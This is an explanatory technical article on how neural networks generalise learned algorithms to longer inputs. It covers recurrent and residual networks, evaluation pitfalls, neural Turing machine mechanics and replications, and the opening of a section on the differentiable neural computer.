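# Neural networks that run learned algorithms on longer inputs than they were trained on: from the neural Turing machine to residual recurrent networks

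## What it means for a network to generalise to longer inputs

Length generalisation is the ability of a trained neural network to give correct answers on inputs longer or larger than any in its training data. A person who has learned column addition on three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit numbers by the same method. Neural networks often can't do the equivalent. Many are nearly perfect at the sizes they trained on but do little better than guessing on inputs not much larger. Since 2014, researchers have worked on this problem mainly by giving networks an external memory, which is storage that can grow without adding trained weights, and by applying the same layers more times to harder inputs. Some of the resulting networks handle inputs many times longer than their training examples, but this doesn't show that they have learned the intended algorithm. They may instead have learned a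 proxy, a procedure that agrees with the algorithm on the training data and on most tests but not on every valid input.

### How the networks work and learn

A neural network consists of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a fixed non-linear function, such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the network by gradient descent, a program runs it on some examples, measures the error with a loss function, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss covers only these examples, so training does not directly measure the network's error on longer inputs.

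A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version, which Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, set out in full, the state *h* at step *t* depends on the current input *x* and the previous state:

h(t) = σ(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b)

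The weights W, U and b are the same at every step, so the network accepts a sequence of any length. During training, derivatives pass back through every step, as if the network were a deep stack with one layer per step. On long sequences, these derivatives can become very small or very large. With a single hidden unit, and leaving aside the slope of σ, each step back multiplies the derivative by the same recurrent weight. Over 100 steps, a weight of 0.9 shrinks the derivative to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a weight of 1.1 enlarges it nearly 14,000 times.

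The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and eases this problem with an internal state *s* that changes mostly by addition:

s(t) = f(t)·s(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

Here g is the candidate new content, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and previous hidden state. When f is 1 and i is 0, the stored value doesn't change, and the derivative passes back through the step without shrinking. The state still has a fixed number of entries, however long the sequence is.

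Very deep networks that are not recurrent had a related difficulty. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. The 34-layer network had the higher error (28.5% against 27.9%), and it also did worse on the training data. To fix this, the paper introduced the residual block, which adds its input x to the output of its layers, F(x), to give y = F(x) + x. If a block should leave its input unchanged, training can push F towards zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce x. With this change the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

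In those image networks every block has its own weights. Several later systems instead use a recurrent block, a group of layers that the network applies repeatedly with the same weights. Each application is an iteration. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, used a four-layer residual block in this way. Ten iterations, with one layer before them and three after, make a network 44 layers deep. At test time the network can run more iterations without new weights or retraining.

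### Memory, computing steps and a rule that holds

The training range is the largest input size, or the largest number of iterations, used in training. A typical experiment fixes this range and tests the network well beyond it. For example, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. To succeed, a network needs enough memory for the larger input, enough computing steps, and a rule that stays correct outside the training range.

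Memory is the easiest to reason about. To reverse a string, a network must store the whole string before producing the first output symbol. A hidden state with a fixed number of entries, each stored to finite precision, can take only finitely many values, so beyond some length two different strings must leave it in the same state. Formal language theory ranks tasks by the storage they require. The lowest tasks need only a fixed number of states, higher ones need a stack on which only the top item is accessible, and the highest need a tape that can be read and written at any position. Delétang and colleagues built their experiment around this ranking.

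The number of operations a network performs is a separate limit. Schoolbook multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² digit products, while an ordinary recurrent network performs a number of operations proportional to *n*. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) compares architectures by this measure. A feed-forward network of fixed size performs the same number of operations on every input. The Neural GPU applies its layers *n* times across an input of length *n*, so its operations grow in proportion to *n*².

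Neither resource helps if the learned rule breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. In principle, a recurrent network can run past its training length by continuing to update its state, but this often fails. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) suggests that long inputs push the network into "unexplored states", hidden-state values that never arose in training and that the network therefore never learned to handle. Small numerical errors can also build up. Delétang and colleagues blamed them for a slight loss of accuracy on longer inputs, even in networks they counted as successes.

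### Running parity by hand

Running parity, or the prefix sum modulo two, needs almost no memory and very few steps, so a network can fail at it only by learning the wrong rule. The input is a string of bits, and at each position the network must output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. A machine with two states, 0 and 1, solves the task. It starts in state 0, switches state only when it reads a 1, and outputs its state after each bit.

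| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State and output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The string has four 1s, so the last output is 0. The same two states serve a string of eight bits or eight million.

A different rule tracks parity in the same way but also counts positions, and from position 41 onwards it outputs the opposite of the state. This rule gives the right answer on every string of up to 40 bits, of which there are about 2.2 trillion, and gets the last bit wrong on every string of 41. Even a training set containing all the strings of up to 40 bits would not distinguish the two rules. Any other behaviour from position 41 onwards would fit the data equally well. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) connects the problem to the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus",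 an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

Something other than the data therefore has to favour parity. Machine learning researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias, and it can come from the architecture, the training method or the starting weights. A preference for machines with few states would be enough here, since the switching rule needs about eighty states and parity needs only two. It takes experiments to find out whether gradient descent on a given network has this preference. Cai, Shin and Song suspected in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) that it often does not, and that networks come to depend on irrelevant features of their training examples, such as their length.

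Definitions of success vary in strictness. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines length generalisation as low error at every size, however large, once the training examples are numerous and complex enough. Cai and colleagues define perfect generalisation as the right answer on every input. A network can meet the first, weaker definition and still always fail on some rare kind of input. Even the weaker guarantee may have little practical value, because, as *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) points out, the training inputs it requires may be impractically long.

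### The tasks

Researchers favour tasks with a known algorithm and an adjustable size, because they can then generate any number of correct examples.

| Task family | Example | What counts as larger | What the larger input requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and sorting | Output a string twice; put a list in order | More symbols | Storage for the whole string, or a count of each kind of symbol |
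| Arithmetic | Add or multiply two numbers | More digits, or more numbers in one expression | Steps in proportion to length for addition, and to its square for schoolbook multiplication |
| Formal-language tasks | Reverse a string; evaluate a bracketed expression modulo 5 | More symbols, deeper brackets | Often a stack that grows with the input |
| Prefix sums | Running parity | More bits | One remembered bit, one step per bit |
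| Mazes | Mark the shortest path from start to goal | A larger grid | More steps, since information has further to travel |
| Chess puzzles | Mark the squares that the best move leaves and enters | A higher difficulty rating | Probably a deeper search; the board stays 8 × 8 |
| Graph algorithms | List jobs so that each follows those it depends on (topological sort) | More nodes and links | A record of the nodes already dealt with, and more steps |

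The format of the input can change what a task requires. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) wrote binary numbers with the lowest digit first, so that carries move in the order the digits are read.

Size is also less clearly defined in some rows than in others. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 32-bit strings and 9 × 9 mazes, then tested on 40-bit and 44-bit strings and 13 × 13 mazes. For chess, they split puzzles at a rating of 1,385, which reflects how often human players solve them. A puzzle that people find hard does not necessarily require a longer computation, so chess is the weakest of these three tests of length generalisation. Mazes can also differ in more than size. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) changed the number of loops and the kind of starting point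 as well as the grid.

### Scores and seeds

Per-symbol accuracy is the average share of output symbols that are right. Exact-match accuracy is the share of test cases in which every symbol is right, and it can be much lower. If a network gets each symbol right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 100-symbol answer is completely right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 500-symbol answer, the probability is below 1%. To get 99% of 100-symbol answers completely right, the network needs 99.99% per-symbol accuracy.

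In practice, errors are seldom independent. A parity network that misreads one bit halfway through a string gets every later output wrong, so its per-symbol accuracy is about 50%. If instead one string in a hundred is entirely wrong and the rest are perfect, per-symbol and exact-match accuracy are both 99%. Guessing on binary output also gives 50% per-symbol accuracy but almost no exact matches. Delétang and colleagues report per-symbol accuracy and count 90% as success, while Price and colleagues count a sum as failed if one digit in a hundred is wrong, so their percentages are not comparable.

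Results also depend on chance. Each training run starts from random weights and uses its examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Delétang and colleagues trained with ten seeds and reported the highest score because, they argued, it better shows whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. The average is closer to what someone should expect from training the network once. If two runs in ten score 100% and the other eight score 50%, the level of random guessing, the best score is 100% and the average is 60%, although no run scored 60%.

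Training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into two groups, one that generalises to longer inputs and one that does not. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained Transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. In a Transformer, each position draws directly on other positions instead of passing a state along. At many network sizes the runs fell into these two clusters, which remained when exact match was replaced with a continuous error score. Results can also vary widely across only a few seeds. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained a recurrent baseline to keep a running sum modulo five on strings of up to 40 symbols. At length 80, seven seeds averaged 69% with a standard deviation of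 22 points.

The best score also improves with the number of attempts. If one run in twenty succeeds, a batch of ten runs will contain a success 40% of the time, and a batch of a hundred will almost always contain one. Identifying the successful run requires long test inputs with known answers, because the runs may perform alike on inputs of the lengths used in training.

### Telling an algorithm from a proxy

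For Knutson and colleagues, learning an algorithm means learning "a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems". Researchers check for this in several ways, which differ a good deal in what they can rule out.

Researchers usually test generalisation on larger random inputs. If the inputs are long enough, they reveal rules tied to the training length, like the one that switches at position 41. Delétang and colleagues regard success at many times the training length as strong evidence that a network has learned the correct algorithm, but concede that they cannot strictly claim anything about strings longer than those they tested.

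Structured inputs are used because random sampling, at every length, almost never produces certain valid but atypical cases. Price and colleagues note that when two random binary numbers are added, the chance that a bit carries *k* times is 2⁻ᵏ. For 30 places, that is about one in a billion. A network could mishandle every such carry and still score close to 100% on random sums of any size. Structured inputs can test these cases, but only if somebody thinks of them.

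Both of those tests measure only whether answers are right. Output agreement measures whether the network gives the same answers as a particular algorithm, including the same wrong ones. The wrong answers are the most informative, since all correct methods agree when they succeed. Knutson and colleagues applied this test to dead-end filling, a way of solving mazes that fails when the maze has loops, and checked whether a network failed in the same way.

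Step agreement means that the network's intermediate states match the algorithm's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the idea to early accounts of physical computation, which require a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states under which the transitions correspond. For parity, one would look for two groups of hidden states and check that a 1 always moves the network from one group to the other. Researchers often search for such states with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity off the network's internal numbers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) stresses that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

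Intervention on internal states addresses that gap. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In a parity network, swapping in a state from the opposite group after bit 4 should flip every output from bit 5 onwards. Li and colleagues used both methods on Transformers that track a sequence of swaps, and found that training led, largely by chance, to one of two mechanisms that differ in reliability on long sequences. However, the intervention test is meaningful only when the mapping between network and algorithm is simple, for example linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under mild assumptions. They obtained perfect intervention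 scores even on language models with random weights.

Proof is the only one of these checks that covers every input, and it requires a network whose behaviour reduces to a finite list of cases. The two-state parity machine has four cases, one for each pairing of state and bit, and checking them proves it correct for inputs of any length. An ordinary recurrent network has no such list, because its hidden state can take a vast range of values. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network to call itself on smaller problems, with its hidden state reset at each call, so they could verify the network by checking a finite set of base cases and reduction rules.

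## The neural Turing machine

A recurrent network with a fixed-size hidden state cannot store enough information for long inputs. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) addressed this by connecting a network to a separate memory, which in the experiments was a table of 128 cells with 20 numbers in each. The name refers to Alan Turing's theoretical model of a computer, in which a head moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite set of rules. The neural version, or NTM, learns its rules from examples by gradient descent. When trained to copy sequences, it worked well on sequences several times longer than its training examples. However, the paper reports only a few tests on long sequences, and other researchers often had trouble training the network at all.

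The NTM's controller can be a feed-forward network or an LSTM. At each step it receives the current input and whatever the NTM read from memory at the previous step. It then produces an output and the settings for one or more heads, which read from the memory or write to it.

### Reading and writing

An ordinary computer reads one memory cell at a time. Gradient descent can't easily learn to do this, because a small change to an address either has no effect or switches abruptly to another cell. Each NTM head therefore accesses all the cells at once, to different degrees. It has a weighting *w*, which gives every cell a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. If M(i) is the list of numbers in cell *i*, the head reads the weighted sum

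r = Σ w(i)·M(i)

A read with a weight of 1 on a single memory cell returns that cell's content, and a read with a weight of 0.5 on each of two cells returns the average of their contents. The result changes smoothly with the weights, so training can adjust them.

Writing has two parts, which Graves and colleagues modelled on the gates of the LSTM. The controller outputs an erase vector *e*, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector *a*. The head first erases and then adds, entry by entry:

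M′(i) = M(i)·(1 − w(i)·e)

M″(i) = M′(i) + w(i)·a

Suppose a cell holds 0.6, the erase entry is 1 and the add entry is −0.3. If the cell has a weight of 1, −0.3 replaces the old value. If it has a weight of 0.1, the new value is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.03 = 0.51. A poorly focused write therefore slightly alters cells that should not change.

### Finding the right cell

The head computes its weighting in four operations. It starts with a content match, which looks for cells that resemble a key vector *k* from the controller. The measure of resemblance, K, is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive number β, the key strength, controls how strongly the best match dominates:

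c(i) = exp(β·K(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β·K(k, M(j)))

For example, suppose one of 128 cells matches the key perfectly and the others have a similarity of 0. The matching cell gets only 2% of the weight with β = 1, but 99.4% with β = 10.

Next, an interpolation gate *g*, between 0 and 1, mixes this result with the head's weighting from the previous step:

u(i) = g·c(i) + (1 − g)·w_previous(i)

The head jumps to the matching cell if g is 1 and stays where it was if g is 0.

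The third operation moves the focus. The controller outputs a shift weighting *s*, which spreads a total weight of 1 over the allowed moves, such as one cell back, no move and one cell forward. The head combines it with *u* by circular convolution:

v(i) = Σⱼ u(j)·s(i − j)

Each cell collects the weight that the shift moves to it from nearby cells. "Circular" means the memory wraps around, so a step forward from the last cell leads to the first.

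Finally, the head sharpens the weighting by raising each weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescaling the results so that they again add up to 1:

w(i) = v(i)^γ / Σⱼ v(j)^γ

The head can combine these operations to access memory in several ways. It goes through a list by keeping g at 0 and shifting forward one cell at every step. It finds the item stored after a known one by matching the known item's content with g at 1, then shifting forward one cell.

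### Why the focus blurs

Sharpening is necessary because the controller's shifts are rarely exact. Graves and colleagues give the example of a head that should stay where it is but whose shift weighting is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for moves of −1, 0 and +1. The blur builds up quickly:

| Distance from the right cell | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one shift | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
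| After two shifts | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| After one shift and sharpening with γ = 3 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0 |

After two shifts without sharpening, the correct cell has 0.66 of the weight. Of this, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 moved correctly both times, and 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 landed one cell off and then came back. The correct cell's share falls to 0.29 after ten shifts and about 0.09 after a hundred, so most of what the head reads comes from other cells.

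Sharpening with an exponent of 3 turns 0.8 into 0.512 and each 0.1 into 0.001. Dividing by the total, 0.514, leaves 0.996 on the correct cell. If the head sharpens after every shift, the weight stays at about 0.996 however many steps follow. Sharpening can't fix a head that is in the wrong place, though, because it favours whichever cell has the most weight. If an inexact shift leaves 0.4 on the correct cell and 0.6 on its neighbour, an exponent of 3 changes the split to 0.23 and 0.77.

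Yang and Rush (2016), in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines*, argue that the blur arises because a soft shift generally has no inverse. If a head moves forward with weight 0.9 and stays put with weight 0.1, then moves back in the same way, only 0.82 of its weight is on the starting cell, whereas a Turing machine's head would be exactly where it started. In their alternative, the head is a point in a plane or on a sphere and moves by exact translations or rotations, which a later move can undo completely. He and Wu also object to the content match, because a graded match gives a distance, which doesn't determine how the learned rule applies to longer inputs.

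### The five tasks

Graves and colleagues trained NTMs with both kinds of controller on five tasks and compared them with an LSTM without external memory. On most tasks the LSTM had far more trained weights than the NTM.

| Task | Required output | Training range | Tests beyond it | Weights: NTM with feed-forward controller / LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The input sequence of 8-bit vectors | 1–20 vectors | Up to 120 vectors | 17,162 / 1,352,969 |
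| Repeat copy | The sequence a given number of times, then an end marker | 1–10 vectors, 1–10 repetitions | Double the length; double the repetitions | 16,712 / 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | The item that came after the queried one | 2–6 items | 12 and 15 items | 146,845 / 1,344,518 |
| Dynamic N-grams | The probability that the next bit is 1 | 200 bits | None | 14,656 / 331,905 |
| Priority sort | The 16 highest-priority vectors, in order | 20 vectors | None | 508,305 / 384,424 |

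In the copy task, the network receives random vectors and an end marker, then must reproduce the sequence with no further input. The NTM learned this much faster than the LSTM. Graves and colleagues show one output each for lengths 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120, and the first four contain very few mistakes. The output at length 120 has a few more wrong bits and one serious error, a repeated vector that pushes every later vector back one place. Because the vectors are random, the output after that point matches only about half of the target bits, no better than guessing. A head that slips by one cell would have this effect, although the paper does not trace the cause. The LSTM copied up to 20 vectors almost perfectly. On longer sequences it got only the beginning right, and the correct part shrank as the sequence grew.

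Repeat copy adds an outer loop, and both networks solved it perfectly within the training range. The LSTM failed when either the sequence length or the number of repetitions doubled. The NTM was almost perfect on longer sequences. When asked for more repetitions, it kept copying fairly accurately but could not identify the last copy, and it produced an end marker after every copy beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues think this is probably because the network receives the count as a single number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the training counts are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a request for ten copies becomes about 1.57 and a request for twenty about 5.05. Training does not determine how the network should treat an input that large.

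In associative recall, the network receives a list of items, each made of three 6-bit vectors, then receives one of them again and must output the item that followed it. The NTM reached almost zero error after about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. With a feed-forward controller, the NTM was nearly perfect on 12 items, twice the training maximum, and its average error was still below one bit per sequence on 15. The memory traces suggest that the network writes a compressed summary of each item into one cell when the item ends. When the query arrives, the network seems to compute the same kind of summary, find the matching cell by content, and shift forward one cell to reach the start of the next item.

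The dynamic N-gram task tests whether the network can keep statistics. For each sequence, a new random table of 32 probabilities specifies how likely a 1 is after each possible run of five bits. The best possible prediction depends only on how often 1s and 0s have followed the current run so far:

P(next bit is 1) = (N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)

If two 1s and one 0 have followed a given five-bit run, the best estimate of the chance that the next bit is 1 is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. The NTM did slightly better than the LSTM but never quite matched the best predictions. Its memory traces suggest that it kept a count for each run in a separate cell. One of its clear mistakes seems to have come from reading the cell for 01111 when the last five bits were 01101.

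In priority sort, each vector comes with a priority between −1 and 1, and the network must output the 16 highest-priority vectors out of 20, in order of priority. Both kinds of NTM did substantially better than the LSTM. Graves and colleagues found that a linear function of a vector's priority closely predicted where the network wrote it, so reading the cells in order gives a sorted list. This method needs enough cells to keep the vectors apart. If a network rounded each priority to one of 128 evenly spaced cells, at least two of 20 random vectors would land in the same cell about four times out of five, and with 40 vectors a collision would be almost certain. The network must therefore have done something more or made some errors. Without tests on longer lists, its success on this task is not evidence of length generalisation.

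### The copying procedure

To find out how the NTM copied, Graves and colleagues plotted what it wrote and read, and where, while it processed a test sequence. From these plots they inferred the following procedure:

1. Move the head to a starting cell.
2. Write each input vector to the current cell, then move forward one cell.
3. When the end marker arrives, return to the starting cell.
4. Read the current cell, output the vector, move forward one cell, and repeat.

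The network learns a program much like the one a human programmer would write, using the content match to return to the start and shifts to step through memory.

The plots support this account. Nearly all the weight is on one cell at a time, the head reads the cells in the order it wrote them, and the vectors it reads match those it added. But this is step agreement on a single example, which is little evidence of how often the network follows the procedure, and the error at length 120 shows that it sometimes doesn't. No one intervened either, for example by swapping the contents of two cells to see whether the corresponding outputs changed places.

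The plots also don't show what the network stores. In *Using Multi-task and Transfer Learning to Solve Working Memory Tasks*, Jayram, Kornuta and colleagues (2018) studied a relative of the NTM in which one controller writes the input to memory and another reads it. After training to copy sequences of 3 to 20 vectors, the network copied sequences of 1,000 perfectly. As in the NTM, the head wrote each vector to the next cell with a sharp focus. But when the input was one vector repeated many times, the stored contents differed slightly from cell to cell, so each cell carried some trace of earlier inputs. When the researchers froze the writing controller and trained a new reading controller to output the sequence in reverse, it did no better than guessing. The network could therefore copy correctly and write to the expected cells without storing each vector separately, as the simple procedure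 requires.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, criticised earlier work for inferring strategies from single examples without testing those inferences. They trained an NTM to reverse sequences of up to 5 vectors, and it generalised to sequences of up to 10. Averaging over 500 inputs of the same length, they saw the head write forwards and then read backwards. To check this, they labelled each memory cell with the input it should contain if the network followed that procedure, and plotted the cells so that similar contents appeared close together. Cells with the same label formed compact clusters, whereas labels based on a wrong hypothesis were scattered among each other. This is better evidence than a single trace, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the stored information as that procedure would.

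### Memory size and relative shifts

The longest copying test used 120 vectors, close to the memory's limit of 128 at one vector per cell. Beyond 128 vectors, the head wraps around to the first cell and overwrites the start of the sequence. Graves and colleagues name the size of the memory as the limiting factor.

The number of weights in the controller doesn't depend on the number of memory cells, so in principle a network trained with a small memory can be tested with a larger one. Jayram and colleagues trained their own design with 30 cells and tested it with 1,024 on sequences of 1,000 vectors. They also trained standard NTMs on sequences of up to 20 vectors and tested them on sequences of 1,000. The best of ten NTMs scored 100% on copying, reversing, outputting every other vector, and judging whether two sequences were equal, but only 50%, the level of guessing, on comparing two sequences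 element by element. The LSTM scored about 50% on all five tasks.

A larger memory requires more computation, because each head computes a weight for every cell at every step. Doubling both the sequence length and the number of cells therefore roughly quadruples the work. The content match also becomes less precise. In the earlier example with β = 10, the matching cell's share of the weight falls from 99.4% with 128 cells to 95.6% with 1,024. A key strength that was high enough in training may be too low in a larger memory, unless sharpening makes up the difference.

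Extra memory cells help only if the learned rule can use them, which is why relative shifts matter. When the gate g is 0, the new focus depends on the previous focus and the shift. "Move forward one cell" is the same instruction at step 5 and at step 105, so a network that learns it on short sequences can also use it on long ones. If the network had to produce a separate key for each position, it would not learn the key for the twenty-first position by training on 20. Graves and colleagues write that the copying loop would not generalise to long sequences without shifts from the previous weighting. Content matching could in principle do the same job, since a cell's content could include its location, but in their experiments building location-based addressing into the network proved essential for some kinds of generalisation.

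### Replications and training problems

Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines*, reproduced the copying result. He trained an NTM with a feed-forward controller on sequences of up to 20 vectors and tested it on 10,000 random sequences at each of several lengths. At length 120, 36 outputs had one wrong bit and the rest were perfect, an exact-match accuracy of 99.6%. No output had a duplicated or missing vector. This is much stronger evidence than the single example from 2014, although Aleš does not report how many training runs it took to get such a network.

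Repeat copy worked less well. Aleš trained on up to 10 vectors and 10 repetitions:

| Test | Sequences with an error, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 20 vectors, 10 repetitions | 78 |
| 20 vectors, 20 repetitions | 104 |
| 10 vectors, 20 repetitions | 4,418 |

The last result is odd because repeating 10 vectors 20 times takes half as many steps as repeating 20 vectors 20 times, and 10 vectors is within the training range. A network that ran one loop inside another should handle the shorter sequence at least as well. What this network learned seems to depend on the particular combination of sequence length and repeat count.

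Other researchers found that training often failed. In *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015) wrote that not every run converged, so they repeated each experiment at least five times and showed the most frequent outcome. The 2014 paper came without source code, and Collier and Beel (2018) examined seven open-source versions in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*. In three, gradients reportedly sometimes became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as 0/0), which ended training. Others learned slowly or had no reported speed.

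Collier and Beel suspected that the starting contents of the memory were partly responsible, since the original description did not specify them. They compared three options over ten runs each: a tiny constant (0.000001) in every entry, random values, and values learned during training. Networks that started with the constant learned fastest on all three tasks. On copying, they reached near-zero error about 3.5 times faster than those with learned values, while those with random values did not solve the task in the time allowed. On associative recall, they were 5.3 times faster than those with random values but only 1.15 times faster than those with learned ones. Five of the seven open-source versions had used random values. However, Collier and Beel tested their networks on the same lengths they trained on, so they did not show whether a constant start also helps the NTM generalise to longer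 inputs.

In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, Faria and Candido Junior (2026) traced the NaN errors to sharpening. If a head's weight is spread over a hundred cells, each has about 0.01. Raised to the power 25, this is 10⁻⁵⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sum of the powers is then also zero, and the network divides zero by zero. Collier and Beel had avoided such failures by restricting the controller's outputs to a fixed range. Faria and Candido Junior instead calculate with logarithms and subtract the largest one before converting back. This gives the same result in exact arithmetic and keeps the sum from rounding to zero.

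A network can also appear fully trained before it is accurate enough for very long inputs. Jayram and colleagues found that their own design reached 100% accuracy at length 64 as soon as its training loss fell to 0.01, but this did not guarantee perfect results on much longer sequences. In one version, trained on reversal, the loss never fell much below 0.01. Its accuracy was perfect up to length 500 but fell to 92% at length 1,000. They continued training until the loss was a thousand times lower to get reliable results at that length. Only one of their ten standard NTMs learned to judge whether two sequences were equal, so the 100% score on that task is not typical.

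### The design in 2026

Faria and Candido Junior ran the most systematic of these tests, using their corrected version of the NTM. They trained ten networks on each of six tasks, including running parity, reversal and binary addition, with inputs of up to 40 symbols. They then enlarged the memory from 96 to 256 cells and tested on lengths 41 to 120. On every task, the best NTM had an exact-match accuracy of 100%, while no LSTM scored above 14% and no Transformer above 65%. The design can therefore learn rules that hold at three times the training length. Accuracy averaged 97% across all the NTM runs, but only 35% of the runs were perfect.

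These tasks differ from the 2014 test. Faria and Candido Junior trained the networks to write out intermediate results, such as the parity after each bit, and fed each output back in as the next input. This gives the networks more guidance than final answers alone would.

They also introduced a simpler version, the P-NTM, which can process a whole sequence in parallel. It has no content match and no recurrent controller inside the memory layer. Each head starts at the first cell and moves only by shifts, which depend on the current input and not on what the network has read. Several shifts in a row are equivalent to one combined shift, so a computer can combine them in pairs, then combine the results, without waiting for each step to finish. On long inputs, this made the P-NTM up to 18.5 times as fast as the standard NTM.

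The P-NTM deals with blur differently too. At test time, it sets any shift weight below 0.01 to zero and rescales the others. Weights of 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005 become 0, 1 and 0, which means no movement. In the P-NTM, 55% of runs were perfect, against 35% for the standard NTM, but its failures were worse. Many runs fell to zero accuracy between lengths 70 and 120, while the standard NTM usually still got some answers right. Faria and Candido Junior suggest that the threshold may not fully prevent errors from building up.

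*Learning to Remember, Forget, and Ignore using Attention Control in Memory* (Jayram, Bouhadjar and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that sequential tasks don't require content matching. Its head keeps the NTM's shifts and sharpening but returns to earlier positions using bookmarks, which are stored copies of past weightings. One bookmark always marks the starting position. The network generalised to sequences about a hundred times longer than those in training. The NTM's copying procedure uses content matching only to return to the start, and a bookmark can do that without comparing cell contents.

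*Modular Neural Computer* (2026) keeps the external memory but does not learn its program. It specifies its modules and their connections analytically, which makes it less general than a learned system but gives stronger guarantees about its behaviour.

The NTM's separate erase and add vectors have a close parallel in current language-model research. Many recent models replace the Transformer's growing record of past text with a fixed-size table that they update at every step. In several of these, a single number controls both how much old content to remove and how much new content to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) instead uses one set of gates for erasing and another for writing. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, this gave better overall results than comparable designs, most clearly when the model had to retrieve specific facts from long texts. But because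 the table's size is fixed, longer texts have to fit more associations into the same space, whereas the NTM can be given more cells.

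## The differentiable neural computer

The neural Turing machine can keep a sequence in order only by storing its items in neighbouring memory cells, and it cannot mark a cell as free for reuse. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, removed both limits with the differentiable neural computer (DNC). The DNC learned to follow routes on a map of the London Underground and to solve small block puzzles, while an LSTM failed at both. But the paper gives little evidence about problems larger than those in training. Later researchers found that the DNC often fails on longer inputs, and that some changes to its memory, controller and training help.

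### Allocating cells and linking writes

The DNC keeps the neural Turing machine's controller, content match and erase-and-add write, but its heads no longer shift between neighbouring cells. Graves and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A neural Turing machine can't prevent stored blocks from overlapping. It can't release old cells, so a long input eventually fills the memory. And once the write head jumps elsewhere, no read head can recover the order of the writes before and after the jump.

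To keep track of free space, the DNC gives each cell a usage *u* between 0 (free) and 1 (in use). After a read, the controller can release the cell through a free gate *f*, one for each read head. The fraction of a cell that stays in use is ψ(i), the product over all read heads of 1 − f·r(i), where *r* is the head's previous read weighting. With *w* as the previous write weighting, the new usage is

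u(i) = [u_previous(i) + w(i) − u_previous(i)·w(i)]·ψ(i)

The DNC then sorts the cells from least to most used and offers them to the write head in that order. The *j*-th cell in the order receives the weight

a(j) = (1 − u(j))·u(1)·u(2)·…·u(j−1)

Each cell gets its free fraction of the weight left over by the earlier cells. For example, usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 give weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0. The write head can mix this allocation with a content match, which lets it update an existing cell instead. A separate gate can block writing altogether.

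The order of writes goes into a separate table, the temporal link matrix *L*. Its entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if the head wrote to cell *i* straight after cell *j*. The update uses a second quantity, p(j), the degree to which cell *j* was the last one written. Here *w* is the current write weighting:

L(i, j) = (1 − w(i) − w(j))·L_previous(i, j) + w(i)·p_previous(j)

p(i) = (1 − Σ w)·p_previous(i) + w(i)

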